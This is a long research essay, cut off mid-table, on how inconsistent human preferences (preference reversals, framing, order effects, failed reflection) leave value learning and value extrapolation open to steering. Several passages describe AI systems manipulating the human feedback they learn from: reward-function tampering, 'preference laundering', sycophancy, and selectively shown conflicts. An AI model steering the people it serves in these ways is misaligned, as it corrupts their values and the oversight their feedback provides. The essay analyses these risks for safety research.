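# Inconsistent human preferences as a weakness in value learning and value extrapolation

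## What is being steered, and what the claim says

Value learning is the attempt to infer, from a person's behaviour, answers or feedback, what an AI system should pursue for that person. Value extrapolation is the further attempt to work out what the person would want after learning more and thinking longer. Researchers turned to these methods because nobody knows how to write human values down as a complete set of instructions. Both methods start from people's preferences, but people rank the same options differently depending on the wording of the question, the order of the questions and the day. A capable AI system, or a person with a stake in the answer, might therefore choose the wording and order that lead to a favoured result. Whether and how far this could work depends on several notions that people often confuse in everyday speech.

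### Preferences, rankings and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". A preference therefore differs from a judgment about one thing alone ("X is good") and from the claim that X is better whatever anybody thinks. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, with ties possible. A utility function assigns each option a number so that $u(X) > u(Y)$ exactly when the person prefers X to Y. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 represent the same preferences. Measuring how strongly someone prefers X takes more information, usually from choices between gambles.

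Such numbers exist only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that whoever finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a utility function cannot represent options the person can't compare. Equal numbers represent indifference, which is different. A person indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds ten dollars, but a person who cannot compare a life in music with a life in law usually still can't when ten dollars is added to one of them. Transitivity is necessary because if someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, then $u(X)$ would have to be larger than itself. For a finite set of options, the two conditions are also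 sufficient, a standard theorem that appears in Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*.

An AI system that acts on learned values typically needs a reward function, which gives each outcome or course of events a number that the system works to make large. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, points out that reward and utility functions rank all outcomes, but human preferences don't have to. A value learner that starts from circular or incomplete preferences therefore has to add something the person did not supply, and whoever influences that addition influences the result.

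### Five departures from a fixed ranking

A preference inconsistency is a pattern of choices or judgements that no single fixed ranking can produce. The simplest example is a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shopper comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and she has no preference between the other balls. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Each choice is sensible, but together they form a cycle. The classic worry about cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which a dealer charges a stamp collector ten cents for each swap around the cycle, for as long as she will pay. The dealer takes her money without changing her values, whereas someone who steers a value learner aims to influence what it concludes a person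 wants.

The second departure is dependence on the frame, meaning the way a choice is presented when the options stay the same. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1948 survey in which 37 percent of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters. Among others who were first asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73 percent said so. Each person answered in only one order, so the survey did not record anyone contradicting himself, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 in every 100 people would have answered differently under the other order. The usual explanation is that the first question reminds people of a norm of even-handedness, which they then apply to the second. A related experiment, on whether unions and businesses may give money to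 political campaigns, supports this explanation. When Stark and colleagues repeated that experiment in several countries, they found no order effect in Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people did not favour one side to begin with. The effect therefore seems to depend on attitudes that respondents already hold.

There are also gaps, where the person has no preference at all. A diner who knows she wants the soup has never ranked the other four dishes and doesn't need to. Some gaps close in only one way once the person thinks about it or learns more, while others could close in several. Still others never close because the person cannot compare the two options. Asked to choose between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda, she may have no answer. A gap creates no contradiction until somebody insists on an answer, which is also when framing matters most.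 Armstrong calls a preference "underdefined" when the person has no strong opinion and her answer varies with the phrasing. He reserves "contradictory" for firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin, and admits that there is no sharp boundary between the two.

Preferences that change over time pose a different problem. A man who loved evenings out has a child and now prefers to be home by seven. His preferences may be consistent in both years, but someone still has to decide which year's preferences count. Some changes look like learning and others like damage, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports that philosophers still dispute which changes are legitimate.

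Random error is the last and least worrying kind of inconsistency. A shopper in a hurry may take the wrong carton of milk, but such slips average out over enough repetitions. Averaging does not remove the effect of a frame that is the same in every repetition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) stress the difference in *Position*: a person who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, while a model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or presentation order.

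### How a procedure gets from preferences to values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which it would score well. The search needs an assumption about how competent the person is. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that IRL assumes the person acts approximately optimally, which fails when the person is still learning. A commuter who drives the long way round may love the river road or may not know about the short cut, and a record of her route fits both explanations.

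Developers of chatbots mostly ask people instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their marks, and the developers then tune the chatbot to score highly on that model. A common formula for the reward model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each option a score $r$ and sets the chance that a rater picks A over B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Suppose a rater's preferences form a cycle, so that she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each three times in four. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, so the model no longer reflects the cycle. If the data leave out the comparison between C and A, the best fit ranks A first, B second and C last. The model then predicts that she would pick A over C nine times in ten, when in fact she mostly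 picks C. Leaving out a different pair puts B or C first. The scores also don't record when a preference was expressed, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat preferences as if they were homogeneous and static.

An extrapolation procedure is meant to work out what a person would want with more knowledge, thought or reflection. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, gives a simple example in its entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. A procedure can also add more arguments considered and better self-knowledge, as the best-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, does. The juice example is easy because the friend lacks only a fact. It is harder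 to extrapolate for a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could serve whatever she would pick from all three at once, serve whatever she would enjoy most, or let her choose for herself. One could also work out what she would ask for after someone explained that her preferences are circular. Arbital acknowledges that this last answer might vary wildly with the explanation, and in that case falls back on the other three options, which may not agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent end point.

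Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after reflection, of a value or of the process that produced it. It is meant to distinguish learning from manipulation. For example, someone may disown a liking for a brand after finding out that it came only from a year of repeated advertising, but will probably keep a love of chess after finding out that it came from a father's teaching. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies a related idea to system design, using "meta-preferences" to limit how far a system may shift a person's beliefs and wants while it tries to serve them. But people always reflect in some state of mind, which may affect what they approve. In another essay, *our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable*, Armstrong wonders whether what people do when drunk reveals their true values, and notes that they will probably be sober when they decide.

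### Three claims of increasing strength

The worry about inconsistent preferences combines three claims. The weakest, underdetermination, is that the evidence and the rules of the procedure allow more than one result. The second, leverage, is that an optimizer can affect which of the allowed results comes out. An optimizer is any system or person that searches for the inputs most likely to bring about a chosen result, and its reach is the set of results it can bring about. The strongest claim, unlimited reach, is that this set contains every result.

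*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) has a running example that helps distinguish underdetermination, leverage and reach. A child torn between banking and medicine will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's rule allows both careers, so the result is underdetermined. It is still underdetermined if a coin toss decides which parent the child asks, but the child has no leverage over it. The child does have leverage if it can choose which parent to ask. In the paper, banking is worth a reward of 10 and medicine 1, so a child seeking reward asks the mother. Even then, the child's reach is limited to those two careers, and neither parent's answer would make it a violinist. For unlimited reach, the child would need some further power, such as the ability to talk either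 parent into giving any answer.

*Our values are underdefined changeable and manipulable* argues that if contingent facts determine our future values, a sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent can manipulate those values by manipulating the facts. This holds only for facts the agent can control, so values can be underdetermined without being open to manipulation. The coin toss, for example, is a contingent fact that the child cannot influence, unlike the choice of parent. How many of the facts that shape human values an agent could control is an empirical question, and the answer will change as optimizers become more capable. A designer cannot simply exclude contingent facts, because the same essay observes that without them the values stay underdetermined, and a system meant to maximise them would have no way to decide what to do.

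### Who the optimizer might be

An AI system that earns reward for the outcome is the obvious candidate to do the steering. Armstrong and colleagues point out that when a system learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target of the optimisation. The system needs no ill will to steer that feedback, and detailed knowledge of the user would make it easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long interaction turns the system's own objectives into the user's recorded wishes.

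An outside party could also do the steering by supplying the data or the arguments, even without access to the system's workings. This could be a company, a lobby, a government or anyone else who gains if the learned values come out a certain way. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers collect people's values as free text, slogans such as "Family Values" often replace personal values, and argues that this leaves the resulting AI systems open to political lobbying.

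The third possibility is a training process that changes people's values without anyone intending it to. If raters score agreeable answers higher, training produces an agreeable chatbot. This tendency is known as sycophancy, and *Full-Stack Alignment* treats it as a fault of current models. The chatbot's answers then affect what its users think and want. *Constructive Alignment* describes a general version of this loop, in which a system estimates a person's well-being from feedback and its actions shape the preferences and beliefs behind later feedback. The process searches for high scores, and any change in people's values is a by-product. Because nobody plans this kind of steering, the only way to detect it is to measure the drift in those values.

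### What each kind of evidence can test

Laboratory experiments hold the options fixed and vary the frame, so they can show that people's answers are underdetermined. When the experimenter picks the frame to get a particular answer, the experiments can also show leverage. They cannot establish unlimited reach, since nobody can try for every result, but a result that experimenters cannot produce however hard they try counts against it. Theorems and formal models can settle the question of reach for the people and procedures that fit their assumptions, but experiments have to test whether real people fit. Philosophical argument bears on whether extrapolation has a single right result, and on when a change that the person endorses still counts as steering. Data from AI systems in use can show whether present-day optimizers have leverage outside the laboratory, and how much. A small effect in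 such data does not rule out a larger effect from a more capable optimizer.

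## Experiments showing that measured preferences depend on the method

There are two common ways to find out which of two things a person prefers. One is to offer both and see which she takes. The other is to ask how much money each is worth to her and compare the answers. If she has a fixed ranking, the two methods must agree. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic built pairs of gambles for which the methods disagree, and predicted the direction of the disagreement.

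### One pair of bets, two questions

One of their pairs consists of a likely bet and a long shot. The likely bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The expected value of a bet, in dollars, is its average result over many plays:

$$\text{likely bet: } 0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95$$

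$$\text{long shot: } 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

The two are one cent apart, so anyone who cares only about the average has almost no reason to favour either.

The experimenter first shows a person both bets together and asks which she would rather play. About an hour later, the experimenter shows her each bet by itself, tells her that she owns a ticket to play it, and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket. Suppose she chose the likely bet, but now asks $3.50 for that ticket and $6 for the long shot. Her prices rank the long shot above the bet she chose, which is a preference reversal.

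*Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments. In the first, 173 male undergraduates answered questions about pairs of imaginary bets, each with a likely bet and a long shot. They chose the likely bet about half the time, and 127 of them (73 percent) then priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and then pricing the likely bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. The students also rated how strongly they preferred each chosen bet. These ratings were just as high for choices that their prices later contradicted, so the students weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

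In the second experiment, 66 students saw 49 new pairs and gave the highest price they would pay, which produced lower prices and fewer reversals. Choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. Students chose the likely bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss and 34 percent when the long shot had the smaller one, but the difference in losses did not affect prices. A relatively large prize on the long shot raised its price but did not affect choices. Giving the long shot both a large prize and a large loss should therefore encourage reversals. In one such pair, 40 of the 66 students reversed.

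Fourteen students took part in the third experiment, one at a time and for real money. Each went through the bets three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The pricing procedure gave him a reason to be honest. After he named a selling price, a roulette wheel produced a random counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount of the counteroffer. Otherwise he played the bet. His price therefore affected whether he sold the bet, but not how much he received for it. Someone who values a bet at $4 but asks for $7 will miss a counteroffer of $5 and have to play a bet that is worth less to him. Eleven of the fourteen still reversed their preferences at least once.

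Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game. The 44 players who finished it gambled with their own money, and seven of them were dealers. Reversals were as common among these players as among the students.

| Setting | People | Chose the likely bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the likely bet higher |
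|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real money, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 | 81% | 10% |

(Each percentage is a share of the pairs in which people made that choice.)

The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, each a mirror image of a favourable one. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the opposite reversal for these bets, because a player pricing a bad long shot would start from its large loss and offer too much to get rid of it. When players had chosen the long shot from a pair, they priced the likely bet higher 76 percent of the time. This result counts against the suggestion that people ask high prices for long shots because they enjoy playing them, since a player who enjoyed them would not pay extra to avoid one.

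The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that flaws in the earlier experiments had produced the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they tightened the controls and strengthened the incentives, expecting the effect to shrink or disappear. They also considered whether students might have suspected the original experimenters of deceiving them because they were psychologists. But the effect persisted. Among students who had chosen the likely bet, the reversal rate was 56 percent when the experimenters paid a flat fee and 70 percent when the bets were for real money.

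### Three explanations and how to separate them

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that pricing and choosing are different mental tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the prize, because it is already an amount of money, and adjusts downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This hardly matters for the likely bet, whose prize is close to its value, but it makes her price for the long shot too high. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he had not been thinking of the odds.

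The second explanation is that people price honestly but have circular preferences. Suppose the woman in the example prefers the long shot to $3.75 in cash, $3.75 to the likely bet, and the likely bet to the long shot. Then she would price the long shot above $3.75 and the likely bet below it, but choose the likely bet when offered both. Regret theory, a rival to the standard economic theory of choice under risk, allows such preferences.

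Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), separated these two explanations by adding a sure sum between the two prices. The woman asked $3.50 for the likely bet and $6 for the long shot, so the experimenter offers her a choice between each bet and $3.75. If she takes the long shot over the cash and the cash over the likely bet, her preferences are circular. If she takes the cash over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the likely bet over the cash, she underpriced the likely bet. They concluded that people mainly overprice long shots. Circular preferences accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the reversals.

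A third explanation is that answers are partly random. Lichtenstein and Slovic had tested a simple version. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the underlying preferences favour the likely bet, and that people sometimes slip when choosing and sometimes when pricing. Let $a$ be the share of answers that favour the likely bet both ways, $d$ the share that favour the long shot both ways, and $b$ and $c$ the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Whatever the two error rates, it follows that

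$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

The first experiment gives about 0.29 on the right-hand side. But $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, reached when $p$ is one half, so no combination of slips fits the data. The other two experiments also give values above 0.25.

More elaborate kinds of randomness are harder to exclude, and they can also distort the test with the sure sum. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, give a hypothetical example in which 100 people choose between the two bets as if by tossing a coin. Each person chooses the long shot over a certain sum of cash 27 percent of the time, and the likely bet over the same sum 7 percent of the time. The chance of the cycle that matches the usual reversal is $0.27 \times 0.93 \times 0.5$, or about 13 percent. The chance of the opposite cycle is $0.07 \times 0.73 \times 0.5$,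 or about 3 percent. An experimenter who asked each question once would see a lopsided pattern and might conclude that many of these people had circular preferences, even though their underlying preferences are transitive.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked the same questions many times. In their main experiment, 184 people considered a long shot with a 25 percent chance of £50 and a likely bet with an 80 percent chance of £12. Each person chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times per sum. The value inferred from these choices was the sum at which the person took the bet half the time. Participants also chose directly between the two bets eight times, and stated a value for each bet four times by moving a slider. To make the valuation task as much like choosing as possible, the slider always started at zero and the instructions never mentioned prices or selling.

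Only 13 of the 184 people reversed when their values were inferred from repeated choices, but 118 did when they stated their values, all but one in the usual direction. Eighty-five people stated a value above £12 for the long shot, which was the most the likely bet could pay, and still chose the likely bet all eight times. On average, people stated £18.32 for a long shot, while the value inferred from their choices was £6.55. For the likely bet, the two figures were £8.87 and £8.18. If circular preferences caused most reversals, the values inferred from choices should have produced them too.

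For value learning, the size of this gap matters more than its cause. A learner using the stated values would infer that 156 of the 184 people valued the long shot more highly, while one using the choices between bets and cash would infer this about only 46. Both would be using honest answers that the same people gave in the same session.

If preference reversals arise because people are asked for an amount of money, they should become less common when people answer in another unit. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested this with 60 people. In the usual version, people owned a gamble and named the sum of money they would take for it. In the new version, they owned a sum of money and named the chance of winning a prize for which they would give it up. Reversals of the usual kind fell from 45 percent of possible cases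 to 17 percent. A model of partly random choice predicted about as many reversals as occurred when people answered in probabilities. When they answered in money, it predicted only 21 percent for the usual kind, less than half the observed rate. Collins and James conclude that the unit of the answer and randomness together explain the reversals.

Eye movements suggest that asking people for a price changes what they look at. In *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021) tracked the gaze of 59 students in Cologne. Thirty of them priced 120 gambles one by one, and the others ranked the same gambles in groups of six without naming any amounts. Those who priced looked more at the prizes, relative to the probabilities, than those who ranked. The more students looked at a long shot, the more they tended to overprice it, though the link was modest, and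 looking at a likely bet had no such effect. Earlier experiments with ranking had reversed the usual pattern, with people more often choosing the long shot and then ranking the likely bet above it.

Together, these experiments indicate that the pricing task is the main cause of the reversals. Randomness adds to their number, and circular preferences add a few more. The experiments do not show that choice, rather than pricing, is the correct way to measure preferences. "Overpriced" only means priced higher than the person's choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna use the word in that sense and take no position on which answers reveal true preferences.

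### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

Answers can depend on the method without contradicting one another, so a designer who checks for contradictions may not detect the dependence. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec demonstrated this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as if it were a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Although the digits were irrelevant to the products' value, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

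Each student's valuations were, however, sensible relative to one another. Almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, in which an arbitrary number shifts the overall level of a person's valuations but later valuations still follow a sensible order.

Suppose a student thinks the better wine is worth 50% more than the ordinary one, but has no firm idea what either is worth in dollars. She may offer $10 and $15 after seeing a low first number, or $20 and $30 after seeing a high one. Both records of her preferences are complete and transitive, and both reflect her judgment about the ratio, so a value learner that checks for contradictions will find none. But if it uses these prices to decide how much wine to give up for something outside the list, such as an hour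 of free time, the first number will influence the decision. To discover this, someone would have to give similar people different first numbers and compare the results. Asking one student more questions of the same kind would not reveal it, because her answers would continue to agree with each other.

Researchers disagree about how strongly an irrelevant number affects valuations. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found only very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries with two possible outcomes. Whatever the size of that effect, the reversal experiments separately show that orderly valuations can be a poor guide to choices. In Loomes and Pogrebna's data, people who stated a high value for one long shot nearly always stated a high value for another, with a rank correlation of 0.92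 (1 would mean an identical order). For the two main likely bets, the correlation was 0.85. But the correlation between the stated value of a long shot and the value inferred from the same person's choices was only 0.17. Anyone who saw only the stated values might have mistaken them for stable preferences.

Collins and James compared answers given in probabilities with answers given in money. The probability answers agreed better with people's choices, but when compared with one another, they more often broke other rules of consistent decision-making. Collins and James point out that reversals can become less frequent just because two methods match better, even if people are no more rational. So a designer who picks the elicitation method with the fewest reversals may not have picked the one closest to what people value.

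### Where the effect shrinks

Reversals are easy to produce in a single session, but how persistent they are varies by setting. One way to reduce them is to make them cost people money. A trader can sell the woman the long shot for the $6 she says it is worth, swap it for the likely bet, which she prefers, and buy the likely bet back for $3.50. She is then $2.50 poorer and owns nothing new. After their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about such a trade. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

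Other experimenters carried the trades out. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, in *Preference Reversal and Arbitrage* (1985), found that the trades reduced the dollar size of reversals more than their number. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), found a stronger effect, with a few trades with the same person nearly eliminating reversals. Grether and Cox, in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), compared market and non-market settings, with repetition and feedback, and reduced reversals by replacing the individual pricing task with markets of several people.

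These results suggest that people who lose money through an inconsistency can learn to remove it. They do not show which of the two answers was right, because the woman can stop the trader by lowering her price for the long shot, raising her price for the likely bet, or choosing the long shot from now on. Most people who answer questions for a value learner never face such a trader, so a rater who gives contradictory answers on different days loses nothing and may never find out.

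In *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference Reversals* (Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński, 2023), people chose between options, priced them, and then tried to recall their choices. In both experiments, with 64 and 86 participants, people who correctly remembered a choice were less likely to contradict it with their prices. Remembering the choice may have reminded them of reasons they would otherwise have overlooked when setting prices, or they may have adjusted their prices to appear consistent. In the second case, the order of the tasks would matter, because the first answer would shape the second.

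Some findings related to preference reversal have not held up well. Eldar Shafir reported in 1993 that people answer differently when asked which option to choose and which to reject. In one problem, people decided a custody case between an average parent and a parent with more marked strengths and weaknesses. Of those asked who should get custody, 64 percent picked the second parent, as did 55 percent of those asked who should be denied it. If both questions measured the same preference, the two percentages should add up to about 100, but they add up to 119. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject.

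Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. The figures for the custody case added up to 102. Two of the eight problems, both choices between lotteries, gave results like the original, two gave the opposite result and four showed no effect. The data fit better with another idea, that people weigh differences more heavily when choosing than when rejecting, so asking them to choose favors the option that already looks better. If that is right, the wording still matters, but predicting the direction of its effect requires first knowing which option people like more.

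Asking for prices can also make measured preferences less sensitive to context. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies that compare choices with stated prices. One study offered 400 people two macarons sooner or three a week later. Among people who chose between the offers, 43 percent chose the three macarons when the earlier delivery was immediate, and 88 percent did when both deliveries were about a year away. Among people who instead stated what they would pay for each offer, 76 and 88 percent favored the three macarons. The proposed explanation is that a request for a price makes people think of what similar goods cost elsewhere, so their immediate situation influences them less. The effect is therefore predicted only for goods with some feature, such as quantity, that tracks market prices. Since prices were less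 sensitive than choices to the delay for macarons, but asking for prices caused the problem with the gambles, a designer can't make a value learner safe from framing just by always using one of the two methods.

For some pairs of options, then, a person's honest answers support more than one ranking, and whoever picks the method influences which ranking is recorded. Two bets have only two strict rankings, and many people give one when choosing between the bets and the other when pricing them, whereas ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict that asking for prices would move favourable long shots up, but none of these experimenters tried to produce an order picked in advance from a large set. They also did not have to overcome a strong preference, since most of their pairs were close in expected value.

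## Experiments on whether reflection repairs inconsistency

The reversal experiments mostly recorded people's first answers, but extrapolation depends on further thought making preferences more consistent. If people reliably fix the inconsistencies they notice, and all fix them the same way, an optimizer has fewer to exploit. Some experimenters have tested this by showing people that their choices break a rule and letting them revise, which often makes the choices more consistent. Others have secretly altered people's answers and then asked them to explain the altered versions, and many people defended views they had never expressed.

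### Savage's correction

The rule in most of the early experiments comes from a dispute between the economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes Allais's example as a pair of choices. The first is between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of \$5 million, an 89 percent chance of \$1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of \$1 million and a 10 percent chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and try for the \$5 million in the second.

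These choices don't form a cycle, and one ranking of the four gambles can contain both. They break a stronger rule called independence, which holds that whatever two gambles have in common should not affect the choice between them. Imagine 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, 89 of them pay \$1 million whichever option she takes. In the second, the same 89 pay nothing either way. The other eleven tickets are identical in both choices: \$1 million on all eleven, or \$5 million on ten and nothing on one. If she maximises expected utility, with $u$ for utility and prizes in millions, her first choice implies

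$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

and her second implies the reverse. A value learner that assumes expected utility therefore has to treat one of her choices as an error, and she has not told it which.

When Allais questioned him, Savage made a pair of choices that violated a rule of his own theory. After thinking it over, he changed one of them, and later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais believed that a reasonable person could stand by both choices, because certainty has value in itself.

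In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) gave business people a version of Allais's problem. According to Mongin's (2019) history of the paradox, the 38 participants made their choices and then read two written answers, supposedly from other participants, one defending the rule and the other defending the value of certainty. They said which answer they preferred and why, and then moved towards the rule when MacCrimmon interviewed them. Mongin points out that a participant could easily mistake an interviewer's clarification for an argument. MacCrimmon also did not report how many people ended up with choices that matched the reasons they accepted.

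Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Each of their 29 participants first read an argument against his own initial choices. Those who had followed Savage's axiom read Allais's argument, and those who had broken it read Savage's. Afterwards, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais had predicted. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before making any choices. Mongin recounts that their ratings tended to favour Allais, but their choices clearly followed the axiom. Their considered view would therefore appear different depending on whether it was inferred from their ratings or their choices.

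Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, regard a larger repetition, with 147 participants and real payments, as confirming the first of these experiments. Of the 60 participants who had broken the rule, 32 followed it after reading the case for it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading the case against. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the total number of violations went from 60 to 61. Since each argument persuaded some participants, an optimizer that could decide which argument everyone read would probably have some influence over the number of violations.

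### Asking people which rules they want

In those experiments the argument came from the experimenter, and some people may have changed their choices to be agreeable. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by first letting people pick from six rules, including independence and transitivity. A participant who selected transitivity and then picked gamble A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. One who turned the rule down would choose between A and C herself. Nobody knew in advance which gambles the rule would apply to.

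Between 82 and 90 percent of the 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, selected each rule, and 83 percent selected transitivity. Each rule also had an opposite, meant to be unappealing. The opposite of transitivity gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. If participants were selecting rules just to please the experimenter or save effort, they should have selected many of the opposites too, but they selected about 11 percent of them.

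The participants then chose among gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the rules. People who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each broken rule beside the choices that conflicted with it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which focused on independence.

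| Rule that people had selected and then broken | Cases | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity only, laboratory | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposites of the rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
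| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

The laboratory results are encouraging for extrapolation, especially those for transitivity, the rule that cyclic preferences violate. When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and treated their choices as the mistake. Tiredness may also explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version where turning down a rule cost a dollar, people selected more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33 percent unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last.

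The online results are less encouraging, because people changed their choices to fit independence exactly as often as to fit its opposite. Online participants pay less attention, and those who selected the opposite tended to have understood the instructions least. Even so, a person changing her choices to fit a principle she has accepted is weak evidence that the principle is a good one. Participants who did worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36 against 17 percent), while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. If some people changed their choices out of deference to a rule, an optimizer could first get a person to accept a plausible principle and then show her only the conflicts that move her choices toward its objective.

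A cycle can also be repaired into different rankings. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Changing only the last preference gives the order A, B, C. Changing only the first gives B, C, A, and changing only the second gives C, A, B. All three rankings are transitive, but each puts a different option first. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to find out whether people tend to revise their choices in a particular direction. For steering, that direction matters more than how many people revise, because a screen that draws attention to one of the three choices might influence which one the person changes.

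### The replications of 2026

Two groups have since re-examined these results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the six rules, but they found evidence for only two of them that people regard violations as mistakes. One is transitivity, and the other requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when C is no longer available. They suggest that the other four rules, which include independence, are harder to understand, so people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out. If they are right, reflection fails where the reasoning is difficult, which is where an extrapolation procedure would have the most to contribute.

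Herweg and colleagues doubt the result for transitivity as well. They object that the absurd opposites made the ordinary rules look attractive by comparison, and that the original experiment gave people no reason to want to break a rule. Their own version had four ordinary rules and no opposites, and called the rules "choice assistants". All 237 participants in the main comparison reviewed all their choices, whether or not they had broken anything. The gambles came from earlier work on regret, and three of them show why someone might defend a cycle:

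| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
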